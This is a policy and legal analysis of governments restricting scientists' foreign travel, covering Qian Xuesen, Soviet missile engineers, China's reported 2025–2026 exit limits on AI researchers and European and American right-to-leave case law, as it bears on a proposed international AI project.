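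Holding Qian also gave China something to bargain with. Xia (2021), in *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*, counts roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students whom the United States kept from leaving, at a time when China had imprisoned about 40 Americans. China released 11 American airmen on 31 July 1955, three days before Washington revoked Qian's order. Marble believed that the two governments had made a trade but could not document it. Beijing clearly made use of the case. On 7 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) told its negotiators to cite a letter from Qian as evidence that Washington was still obstructing Chinese students.

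### The people who stayed

Unlike Qian, most of the others did not leave. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American body concerned with student exchanges, reported that about 150 people had been detained. Only 39 of them had left by the end of the year before its report, although the last detention orders ended in the summer of 1955.

That is 26 per cent, which can support opposite conclusions. Perhaps the delay worked, because people found jobs and raised children in America while they waited. Or perhaps most had never been determined to go, in which case the government restricted nearly four people for each one it needed to. Both readings have complications. Washington had also spent $10 million on emergency aid to more than 3,600 Chinese students and scholars, which made staying easier. A Chinese negotiator complained that many who wanted to go did not apply because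 they feared interrogation, according to the State Department's *Telegram 354 from Geneva*.

The process for choosing whom to hold was also not very transparent. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (1954) shows that in June 1954 the Defense Department judged which students were a security risk, and the attorney general agreed to release the rest in small groups. A student who wanted to go home had to wait for officials in the Defense and Justice Departments to agree that he was not a risk.

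### The flight to Pyongyang

The Makeyev design bureau, in Miass in the Urals, built the Soviet Union's submarine-launched missiles. After the Soviet collapse, its staff were short of money. A man who said he had Moscow's approval asked officials in Miass whether their employees would like to work in China or North Korea, according to *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Reuter report in The Independent. Ten went to North Korea that August. In October, Russian authorities stopped another group from boarding a flight from Moscow to North Korea, and later expelled two North Korean diplomats.

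Business Insider's *Russian scientists in the 90s may have given North Korea its newest* dates the arrests to 1992 and describes a group of about 60 scientists, plus their families. A Washington Post article, reprinted by IOL as *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, dates the episode to the summer of 1993 and gives a total of more than 60 people, including relatives. The 1992 date fits the Reuter report better.

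This was about as easy as a border stop could be, because the recruiter had approached local officials and dozens of people from one secretive town turned up at the same airport with their families. Even so, the first ten had already left.

Stopping the group at the airport prevented a large team from moving together, which matters if much of the skill belongs to the team rather than to its individual members. It apparently did not keep the designs out of North Korea. A missile that North Korea launched in June 2016 seems to have the same engine and many of the same design features as a Soviet missile that was for sale in 1992, according to The Daily Beast's *N. Korea Missiles May Be Based on Soviet Designs, Documents Suggest* (2017). The evidence for how the designs got there is partly circumstantial, and drawings or engines could have arrived without the help of anyone in that group.

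North Korea's famine and lack of money may also help explain the gap of more than twenty years, so the gap is weak evidence that the stop worked. Better evidence is that seven of the eight reported tests of that missile in 2016 failed, as one would expect if the engineers had somebody else's design but lacked its creators' experience. If that is why the tests failed, keeping the team in Russia may have had some effect even though North Korea got the design.

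Unlike Washington in Qian's case, Moscow does not seem to have turned loyal scientists into enemies. The scientists had wanted to leave because they needed money, and stopping them at the airport did not address that need.

### What a border check misses

Missile engineers in 1992 had to go where the factories were, but an AI researcher kept at home can still advise a foreign lab by video call. An exit control would therefore also need a ban on assistance, which authorities would have to enforce even when calls are encrypted.

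Officers also need to know whom to look for. The American negotiator Johnson (1955), in *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, told his Chinese counterpart that foreigners could leave the United States without an exit permit. The government therefore had to issue an order against each person it wanted to keep. Airlines now send passenger lists to the authorities before departure, which helps officers find a name, but they still need to know which names to look for.

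A joint project could start its list with the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. If it required approval for every foreign trip and each person made three a year, a panel would have to decide 15,000 applications annually, or about 60 every working day. If 50 of the 5,000 would ever accept a forbidden job, the other 99 per cent would be asking permission for holidays, conferences and funerals that threatened nobody. A shorter list would be fairer, but officials would have to guess correctly who was important and who was tempted.

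Member states would also have to share the list. American officers do not routinely check people driving into Canada, so a researcher could otherwise drive from Seattle to Vancouver and catch her flight there. But a spy in any member government could then use the list to find researchers to recruit.

Exit controls would not stop a covert project at home, because nobody has to cross a border to join it. They could even help it find staff, since they keep skilled people in the country who are not allowed to do frontier work.

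### Ruth and Marek at the airport

Suppose Ruth and Marek's company is American, Marek has no green card, and the US government considers his country a potential enemy. The two of them book seats on the same flight.

Ruth can board because she has a valid passport and the departure rules for foreigners don't apply to her. The State Department can revoke a passport on national-security grounds, but it would have to act against her by name before she left. If the company were Taiwanese, the approval rule wouldn't apply to her because private investors funded her work. In South Korea, her employer might learn from immigration records that she had left.

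An officer could stop Marek under the scientific-knowledge ground. He would have 15 days to ask for a hearing, where he could argue that the lab at home is commercial and has nothing to do with the armed forces. The government could answer with evidence he could not see. As with Qian, immigration law would require him to leave while the order forbade it, because his visa depended on a job that no longer exists. To resolve this, the government would have to give him a new right to stay and some way to earn a living.

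Stopping Marek from leaving would help the joint project by keeping him within reach of American courts. Prosecutors could enforce export law and a ban on assistance while he was in California, but both would be nearly useless against him once he was home. This advantage would last only as long as the order did. Meanwhile, his government could demand his return, and it might detain an American engineer to strengthen its case.

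## China's reported travel limits on AI researchers

China has reportedly limited foreign travel by AI researchers at private companies since early 2025. Officials began with advice about where not to travel, and by 2026 some researchers needed permission for every trip abroad. These limits are the closest existing parallel to the exit controls a joint project might want. Most of the evidence for them comes from anonymous sources. China also published two regulations in 2026, Orders 837 and 841, but they are much narrower than the restrictions journalists have reported.

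### What journalists have reported

The first reports came soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States because it feared data leaks, theft of technology and poaching. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that executives who went anyway had to declare their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

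Later that month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. The formal reason, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes presented such arrangements as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. (The Next Web dates the DeepSeek episode to 2026, which is a year too late.)

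On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals to get approval before going abroad. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (ThePrint, 2026), which carries the full story, describes the people already notified as a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives. State companies had long held their senior executives' passports, and university researchers and nuclear scientists had faced travel limits for years, but extending such limits to private firms was unusual. Some engineers at these firms already had to report their trips, but did not necessarily need permission.

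Bloomberg did not say how many sources it had. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, and *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Reuters, 2026) said Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Next Web's summary goes further than Bloomberg did, describing researchers at more companies handing over their passports and several thousand people coming under the controls. The text ThePrint carried mentions passport custody only at state enterprises and says it is unclear how many AI staff the new rule will affect.

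On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people about the family requirement, and Beijing planned to add more names over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk explains in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) that the restrictions are not a blanket travel ban and that it is unclear whether they cover every listed person's family. The Korean newspaper Herald Business adds in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026) that China already restricted the families of people who work on other critical technologies.

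| Date of report | Outlet | Reported measure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Advice to avoid the United States | Unnamed |
| March 2025 | The Information | Passport custody for some DeepSeek staff | Unnamed |
| 25 March 2026 | Financial Times | Exit ban on two founders of the startup Manus | Three people |
| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg | Prior approval for some AI staff at private firms | Unnamed, number not given |
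| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg | Prior approval for some executives' families | Several unnamed people, two of whom knew of notifications |

These reports are consistent with one another, and several experienced newsrooms would have to be wrong for all of them to be false. But Bloomberg published both the May and September reports, and many of the articles about them in other languages only repeat its reporting, so they are not independent confirmation.

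### Two founders in Beijing

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in 2025 for about $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of its Singapore-based co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

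In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By late September Meta had started to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, Newtalk reported. The planning commission and other agencies also told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they got clearance. Bloomberg mentioned the ban on the two founders in its May report but did not say whether it had ended.

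Unlike the approval rule, the Manus case involved a specific suspected breach, and officials restricted two named people while they investigated it. Bloomberg's sources said the plan to restrict AI staff wasn't necessarily linked to Manus, and Newtalk notes that there is no evidence the affair caused the family restrictions.

The ban may still discourage other researchers who have moved abroad from visiting China. Xiao and Ji had already moved abroad, and they were barred from leaving because they came back for a meeting. A Chinese founder in Singapore who read about this would have good reason to hold such meetings by video instead.

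### Order 837 and the employer

The first of the two published regulations, State Council Order 837, mainly concerns companies. China's cabinet issued the order, which governs outbound investment and has been in force since 1 July 2026. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the order's limits on personnel. They cover sending technical staff across borders, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad, when these activities relate to exports that China prohibits.

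The reference to technical guidance could cover advice by video call, which a border check would miss. But most of these activities need an organiser, such as a company that sends staff abroad by moving its research team from Beijing to Singapore. An investment rule is awkward to use against an engineer who resigns, buys her own ticket and finds a job when she arrives, because nobody sent her.

The order also applies only when China prohibits the export in question. China's list of controlled technologies has included some AI since 2020, such as algorithms that recommend videos. General skill at training large models would be as hard to define on that list as on the American one.

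### Article 4 of Order 841

The second regulation applies directly to individuals. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang had signed Order 841, on exit and entry administration, and that the government announced it on 31 July 2026. It took effect on 15 September. The text is more limited than AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) suggested when it called the restrictions "sweeping". Article 4 lets authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving in three situations, according to the Chinese and English text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

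| What the citizen did | Who may impose the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the provincial government where the person lives, after an embassy or other body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
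| Broke rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No limit stated |

The technology clause is the one most likely to affect AI researchers, and it is looser than the other two. The document-fraud clause applies only after officials have imposed a penalty. The technology clause requires a violation but doesn't say that a court or agency must establish it first, so the ministry seeking the ban could apparently also decide that the violation took place.

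The technology clause also sets a low standard of harm. It requires only that the violation "may endanger" industrial or technological security, while someone who broke the law abroad must have endangered national security. A researcher who described an unlicensed training method to a friend at a foreign lab could meet the lower standard even if the friend never used it. Both kinds of security are also broad, since industrial security might include the commercial position of Chinese companies.

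The missing time limit is the harshest feature. Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that this is the only category without a fixed term. Open research would take only about two years to match even a tenfold improvement, so an indefinite ban could outlast the secret it protects by decades. A ministry might well lift the ban sooner, but Article 4 does not require it to.

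The clause about conduct abroad particularly affects people who have left China, because a ban under it starts on the day they return. Suppose a Chinese engineer works for an American lab for three years and Beijing decides that this work was illegal and endangered national security. She is safe from an exit ban as long as she stays away, but if she visits her parents in China, she may be unable to go back to her job.

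### Notice, with an exception

Article 6 gives people some protection by requiring the authority that imposes a ban to tell them in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. This is better than finding out at the airport without explanation, which people under Chinese exit bans have often described.

However, the authority need not tell the person anything if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ministry that bans a researcher from leaving the country to protect sensitive technology could easily claim that an explanation would reveal why the technology is sensitive. The exception could therefore apply most often to the people this clause covers. Border officers may tell the researcher only what the authority has told them to.

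The timing of the notice is also somewhat uncertain. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the authority must notify the person before imposing the restriction. Article 6 requires the authority to inform both the immigration service and the person, but doesn't clearly require it to inform the person beforehand.

Article 3, a less noticed provision, may be more useful to border officers. It allows them to ask travellers why they are travelling, demand documents and electronic data, and refuse to let anyone who lies leave. If a researcher says she is going on holiday but her phone contains an invitation to a job interview in San Francisco, officers can stop her even if she has not broken any export rules.

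### A rule about conduct, a list of people

Song and Guan conclude that, under Order 841, authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer. The wording of Article 4 supports this conclusion, because all three clauses depend on something the person did.

The approvals that Bloomberg described seem to work differently. Officials reportedly chose people for the list based on their importance to the country, "rather than just their seniority or place of employment". This makes the difference slightly smaller, since officials seem to have considered each person individually instead of listing everyone at DeepSeek. But they judged people by the value of their work and knowledge, and nobody has suggested that anyone on the list broke a rule.

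Order 841 can't be the original legal basis for the approvals, which began early in 2026, months before the State Council published the order. Song and Guan also say that it doesn't create a new system of exit approval. It justifies restricting families even less, since an executive's eight-year-old child hasn't broken any export rule and doesn't know any training recipes.

The government may be relying on other laws. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving if the person may endanger national security and interests. It does not require a violation, so a ministry could use it against an engineer with a clean record. China's law on state secrets also requires people with access to them to get approval before going abroad, which would match the reason reportedly given to DeepSeek's staff. But the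 secrets law would apply to a private company's researchers only if they handled state secrets, and a commercial lab's training methods don't become state secrets merely because they are valuable.

Employers may also exercise much of the control. Song and Guan explain that an organisation's internal approval and passport custody are legally separate from an exit ban. They are writing about public officials, but the same distinction should matter at a private lab. Someone who travels without her organisation's approval has generally broken only an internal rule, and the border service will stop her only if a competent authority has issued a formal restriction. But if the company holds her passport, it can prevent her from travelling abroad without any formal restriction.

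The two lawyers advise technology companies to sort staff by the sensitivity of their work and check those in more sensitive roles before foreign trips. They name AI researchers among those who deserve particular attention, and recommend a compliance review for anyone planning to join a foreign competitor. This is sensible advice for a company worried about export penalties, but an employer that followed it cautiously would end up restricting people because of their occupation, which the lawyers say the order doesn't let the state do.

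Suppose an engineer at Alibaba who has never broken a rule wants to attend a conference in Seoul. Under Article 4 she can go, but if she is on the unpublished list, she has to apply to an authority that Bloomberg did not identify. Neither the criteria nor the deadline for a decision is public, and a refusal might not come with a written decision she could challenge. Taiwan's approval rule, by contrast, has published criteria and an end date. The Chinese list's secrecy would matter under human rights law, which requires a restriction on leaving to have a clear basis in law.

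### Beijing's reasons

The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg, so the reasons for the approvals come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. They said that Beijing wants to stop key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States, and that it sees some executives' work as critical to national security. Officials gave the 2025 travel advice partly because they feared that the United States might detain an executive to gain diplomatic leverage. They may have had in mind Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested at Washington's request in 2018 and who did not get home for almost three years.

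Officials have said more about the published rules. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that, a week before Order 841 took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China said its measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. Song and Guan describe the order as an attempt to balance openness and security. These assurances may be accurate about Order 841, but they do not address the approvals, which reportedly target people with legitimate reasons to travel.

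Beijing's worry about poaching is reasonable, since American companies can offer enormous salaries and most of the researchers Meta first named for its superintelligence lab were born in China. Its worry about leaks is less reasonable for DeepSeek, which has published detailed papers on its main models and let anyone download their weights. DeepSeek's staff can still reveal plans, data sources and failed experiments, but they don't have to travel to do it, and information can leave a lab in other ways. InternetUA reported that in September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their own users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic said it had received 12.1 million such requests from DeepSeek in 14 days. If that is right, an American company was receiving confidential information about Chinese users in a way that limits on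 engineers' travel would not prevent.

### The critics

The Next Web says that holding researchers' passports amounts to an exit ban, applied informally and without judicial review. It also predicts that the controls will become harder to enforce as they cover more people.

The practical objection to the restrictions is that they make Chinese labs less attractive places to work. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). China has offered many such incentives. Song-Chun Zhu, for example, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a generously funded AI institute in Beijing. A researcher weighing a similar offer today would also have to consider whether she could leave China later.

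Alexander Yen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argues in the Australian Institute's article that Western countries became scientific centres because talented people could come, work and leave, and that copying Beijing would turn these countries into "gilded cages". He still wants them to take the risk of departures seriously. He suggests that the state could reasonably ask researchers trained with public money for a cooling-off period, repayment or reports on later jobs.

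Yen supports his case by wrongly claiming that no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies have been publicly reported. Wu Yonghui's move to ByteDance and Yao Shunyu's to Tencent are both counterexamples. Yen's argument for openness doesn't depend on the claim, but a government that believed it would underestimate how well China was already recruiting when those researchers' Western employers were under no controls.

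### Have the limits changed anyone's plans?

Very little is known about the effects on individual researchers. The reports show that some people have received notices and that two founders could not return to Singapore when they wanted to. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the founder of a leading Chinese AI startup canceled a trip to the United States after guidance from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but he rarely appears in public, so his absence is weak evidence of a travel restriction.

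None of these reports identifies a researcher who emigrated early to avoid the restrictions or refused to come home because of them. Bloomberg predicted that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. This is a plausible and familiar worry about exit controls, but in China it is so far only a forecast. The claim that the limits have damaged research collaboration is also based mostly on predictions.

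Public statistics don't yet reveal much about the effect of China's travel limits. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but most of that fall must have come before China introduced the approvals, and the figure isn't specific to Chinese researchers. The United States also introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas in September 2025. If fewer Chinese engineers arrive in California in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how many were stopped by China's limits rather than by American visa policy.

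Absences from conferences are also hard to attribute to Chinese travel limits. A speaker from China who doesn't attend might have lacked exit approval or a visa, or might have decided not to apply for either. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. Researchers whom officials have refused also have good reason to keep quiet, especially if they hope to be approved later.

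Researchers could learn more in a few years by tracking careers. The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek's researchers did this using the names on published papers, and others could repeat it for people who entered the field before and after 2026. A comparison with Chinese scientists in fields without new restrictions would remove some of the effect of American visa policy. Because the list is secret, it would still be hard to distinguish restricted researchers from colleagues who only feared restriction. Students who decide in 2026 to build their careers abroad may not appear in such data until the end of the decade.

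It is equally hard to say whether the limits have kept valuable know-how in China. Bloomberg gave no figures for applications or refusals, and a count of refusals wouldn't distinguish people who planned to defect from people who planned a holiday. The progress of Chinese models doesn't show whether the limits worked either, because Chinese labs were catching up before the controls began.

The limits could help a joint project by discouraging some researchers from returning to China. Suppose that Marek's home country is China and that China has stayed outside the project. If he accepts the offer from the lab at home, he and his wife and children may need permission for every later trip, a risk the contract probably doesn't mention. Someone in his position might decide to stay in a member state and work on medical imaging. But if he does go home, the project will find it much harder to win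 him back, because he would need Beijing's approval even to come for the interview.

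## The right to leave one's country and the state-secrets exception

China's limits on AI researchers and the American rule for stopping departing foreigners who have technical knowledge both interfere with the right to leave a country. Governments may restrict that right to protect national security, and several have done so to keep people who knew secrets from leaving. No international court has ruled on an AI researcher's case, but judges have heard cases involving rocket engineers, army officers and a former spy.

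### The treaties and their members

In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 13(2) begins: "Everyone has the right to leave any country, including his own". The Soviet delegation had wanted to make this right subject to each country's laws, and it abstained from the vote on the Declaration as a whole.

The Declaration is not a treaty, but two later treaties protect the same right. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. Any restriction must be provided for by law and necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights (1963) protects the right to leave in the same words, with a similar list of exceptions. People can enforce that right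 at the European Court of Human Rights.

| State | Party to the Covenant | Accepts individual complaints to the UN committee | Party to Protocol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | Signed, never ratified |
| United States, Japan | Yes | No | Not open to it |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Not open to them |
| Israel | Yes | No | Not open to it |
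| Russia | Yes | Yes | Until September 2022 |
| China | Signed, never ratified | No | Not open to it |

All nine of Forethought's proposed founders have therefore accepted the right to leave, but only two have accepted a court that can enforce it against them under Protocol 4. The United States and Britain, where most of the largest labs are, have not accepted one. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that people could not rely on the main articles directly in American courts. According to the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the separate treaty that set up the complaints procedure has 116 parties, and neither country is one of them.

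Britain signed Protocol 4 in 1963 but has not ratified it. In 1985 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was still considering ratification, because some provisions might conflict with British law (Hansard (1985)). A researcher whom Britain stopped from leaving could still invoke her right to private and family life under the main Convention. In 2005 the Strasbourg court accepted that argument from a man whose passport Turkey had confiscated, although Turkey has not ratified Protocol 4 either.

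China signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998, according to the Foreign Ministry's *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*. Its specific provisions do not bind China until China ratifies it, as Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains. As a signatory, China must still avoid defeating the Covenant's object and purpose, but nobody has a practical way to enforce that duty.

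### The test for a restriction

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) gives the fullest account of what the Covenant allows. The committee's members are independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Its comments do not formally bind states, but courts often rely on them. A government that wants to stop someone from leaving has to satisfy five conditions.

1. A law authorises the restriction, with precise criteria. Officials may not have unlimited discretion.
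2. The restriction serves one of the aims that the Covenant lists.
3. It can actually achieve that aim.
4. No less intrusive measure would achieve it.
5. The burden on the person is proportionate to the interest at stake.

The last three make up the proportionality test. Officials and judges must apply it to each case as well as to the law. They must also act quickly, give reasons and not discriminate, for instance by national origin.

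The right covers holidays as well as emigration, and it includes the right to get a passport and to choose the destination. The committee also wants states to protect people's freedom of movement from private interference. Allowing an AI company to withhold its engineers' passports would be hard to reconcile with that position.

The committee says a restriction fails the test if, for example, it stops someone from leaving a country "merely on the ground" that she holds state secrets. "Merely" leaves some room for a government that has further evidence about where she is going and what she plans to do there.

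The committee is also concerned about obstacles such as demands for an exact travel route, an invitation or an employer's supporting statement, and limits on families travelling together. Taiwan's approval panel asks for an itinerary and any invitation, and Beijing reportedly requires approval for some executives' families. Either requirement could be lawful under the Covenant, but a government would have to show why it was necessary.

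### Three cases against Russia

Arkadiy Bartik joined Raduga, a Soviet state agency that developed rocket and space devices, in 1977. He resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for foreign travel. Officials refused to issue it until 2001 because of the secrets he had seen.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bartik v. Russia* (2006) describes the thin review Bartik received. A commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons. The Moscow City Court asked other design bureaus whether some of the information was still sensitive, but none replied. It then relied on a witness responsible for security at Raduga. No Russian court considered whether a visit to his sick father would threaten national security.

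The Strasbourg court accepted that the ban had a basis in Russian law and that national security was a legitimate aim, but it could not see how the ban served that aim. The Soviet Union had combined travel bans with censorship of letters and a prohibition on unsupervised contact with foreigners. Once Russia dropped the censorship and the limits on contact, a person who wanted to reveal a secret could do it from home. Bartik had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years by the time the ban expired. The judges ruled for him unanimously and awarded him €3,000 for his distress.

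Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, where he had access to the results of secret rocket tests. After he retired in 2004, Russia refused him a passport for more than four years, so he could not visit his relatives in Latvia. The government argued that foreign spies or terrorists might get hold of the information, and that he had accepted a possible travel ban in return for a 20 per cent pay rise.

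In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights called the suggestion that Soltysyak might be abducted abroad "mere conjecture", since Russia had never assessed the risk to him. The court repeated that he could pass on secrets without travelling or meeting anyone. Every other member of the Council of Europe had by then abolished bans on private travel abroad for people who knew state secrets, or had never had one, so Russia needed "a particularly compelling justification". The last eight months of Soltysyak's ban also had no legal basis, because they went beyond the five years in his contract.

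Ten more people won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Gennadiy Berkovich's employer, a bureau that designed air-defence weapons, had sent him on business to France, China and Greece, but it kept his passport when he left the job. Igor Boldyrev, an officer, had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times during his service. After he retired, he could not visit his sick mother or go to her funeral, and a Moscow court said that his parents' poor health had no legal significance. Russia had let both men travel while their knowledge of state secrets was current, then stopped them when it was older.

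The government again argued that the applicants had agreed to the ban. The Court answered that they had signed standard contracts whose terms they could not influence, and that their extra pay had stopped when they left the job. It added that consent could not justify the ban anyway, because the ban did not serve its purpose. This matters for a joint project that hopes to pay researchers to promise to stay in the country. A contract that Ruth negotiated freely, and that paid her throughout the ban, would be fairer than Berkovich's, but a court could still ask what the ban achieved.

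Russia did not change its law. Its Constitutional Court had told officials in 2012 to consider the nature of the secrets and the purpose of the trip, but lower courts continued to check little more than the paperwork. In *Baranov v. Russia* (2020), a former security officer brought the same complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, so its citizens can no longer bring new cases about such bans to the court.

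These judgments are strong authority against barring everyone who has seen secrets from leaving the country, but weaker authority against stopping someone who plans to work for a foreign weapons programme, because none of the twelve men had such a plan. In Bartik's case the Court also noted that Armenia and Ukraine restricted permanent emigration by people with secrets but let them take private trips. It did not decide whether those laws were acceptable.

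### The Soviet refusals

The Russian rule descended from a harsher Soviet one. From the late 1960s, many Soviet Jews applied to emigrate to Israel, and officials often refused on the ground that the applicant knew state secrets. Those they refused became known as refuseniks. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied in 1970 and left in 1987. Natan Sharansky, a computer specialist who had worked at an oil and gas institute, was refused on security grounds in 1973 and later spent nine years in prison.

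The Soviet Union had ratified the Covenant in 1973, but applicants usually had no date on which their secrets would expire and no independent body to appeal to, so officials did not need to show that a secret existed. A joke of the time was that the secret an engineer had to protect was his field's ten-year lag behind the Americans.

Andrei Sakharov knew real state secrets, because he had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The government cited those secrets in 1975 when it refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. But he had lost access to classified work seven years earlier and had since become the country's best-known dissident, so the government also had a political reason to keep him at home. No outside judge could separate the two motives. He did not travel abroad until 1988.

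A Soviet law of May 1991, passed seven months before the Soviet Union collapsed, gave people applying to leave a right to go to court and required employers to tell staff about travel restrictions before giving them access to secrets. The United States had pressed Moscow over emigration for years. Its Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 withheld normal trade terms from communist countries that denied their citizens the right to leave. An American government that stopped AI researchers from leaving would have to explain how its practice differed from the Soviet one.

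### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu's case is harder than those of the Russian officers because he had revealed secrets. He was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and secretly photographed the site. He left his job in 1985 and gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Vanunu finished his sentence in April 2004, but Israel has not let him leave. According to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), written for a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, he still could not leave in September 2026. After his release he also could not speak to foreigners without permission or go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing. He married a Norwegian professor in 2015 and asked to join her in Norway. In December 2019 Israel's Supreme Court refused to lift the restrictions, reasoning that he would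 almost certainly publish more information if they were lifted. Vanunu reported in July 2024 that the authorities had renewed the restrictions for another year, but his online account has since disappeared.

Israel can point to Vanunu's past conduct, which Russia could not do with Bartik, and a court has reviewed the ban. Yet Vanunu last worked at Dimona more than forty years ago. Annual renewal has not kept the ban short, because at each review officials can cite the same secrets and his willingness to talk about them.

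A travel ban needs other restrictions to work because, as the Strasbourg court noted, people can reveal secrets from home. Israel also monitors Mordechai Vanunu's phone and internet use and punishes unauthorised contact with foreigners; he went back to prison for three months in 2010 for breaking these rules. These measures restrict his speech and privacy in addition to his travel, and a joint project that copied Israel's approach would have to justify all of them.

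### Kent and Agee

The United States has no general law against citizens leaving with secrets, but it has often withheld passports. Officials refused one to the painter Rockwell Kent and demanded a sworn statement about whether he had been a Communist. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. It held that the Fifth Amendment protects the right to travel as part of liberty, and that Congress had not clearly authorised the secretary of state to refuse passports because of people's beliefs. The Court did not decide whether Congress could have done so. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), it struck down a statute that denied passports to Communist Party members whatever the purpose of their trip.

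In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the State Department could revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany. Agee had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and agents, and had published names. The department revoked his passport in 1979 and offered him a prompt hearing. The Court held that national security can justify limiting the freedom to travel abroad, and that the government may act where a person's conduct is likely to cause serious damage.

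Ruth's position lies between these cases. Like Kent, she has broken no promise of secrecy to the government. But the government would object to what she planned to do, as it did with Agee, and it could argue that a frontier training run abroad would cause more harm than his list of names. Her lawyers would reply that Agee had already done what the government wanted to prevent, while she had only accepted a job. American courts would probably give her less protection than Strasbourg gave Bartik, especially if Congress had clearly authorised the ban.

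Revoking a passport after its holder has gone abroad, as happened to Agee, can backfire. In June 2013 the United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport as he was leaving Hong Kong. He got stuck in Moscow, and Russia later gave him citizenship.

### The best case for stopping Ruth

A government that wanted to stop Ruth from leaving the country would do best to make a case about her individually rather than rely on a general list of researchers. It would need to establish five things.

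1. A frontier AI programme outside the joint project could cause grave and irreversible harm.
2. Ruth has secret knowledge that would substantially help the lab she plans to join, and the lab has the chips to use it.
3. No milder measure would stop her from using it there.
4. The ban is short and ends on a fixed date.
5. An independent judge reviews the evidence and can lift the ban.

The state would also pay her for as long as the ban lasted. Such a ban would avoid most of what the European Court of Human Rights criticised in the Russian one, because it would be based on her actual plans and she could still visit a sick parent in a member state.

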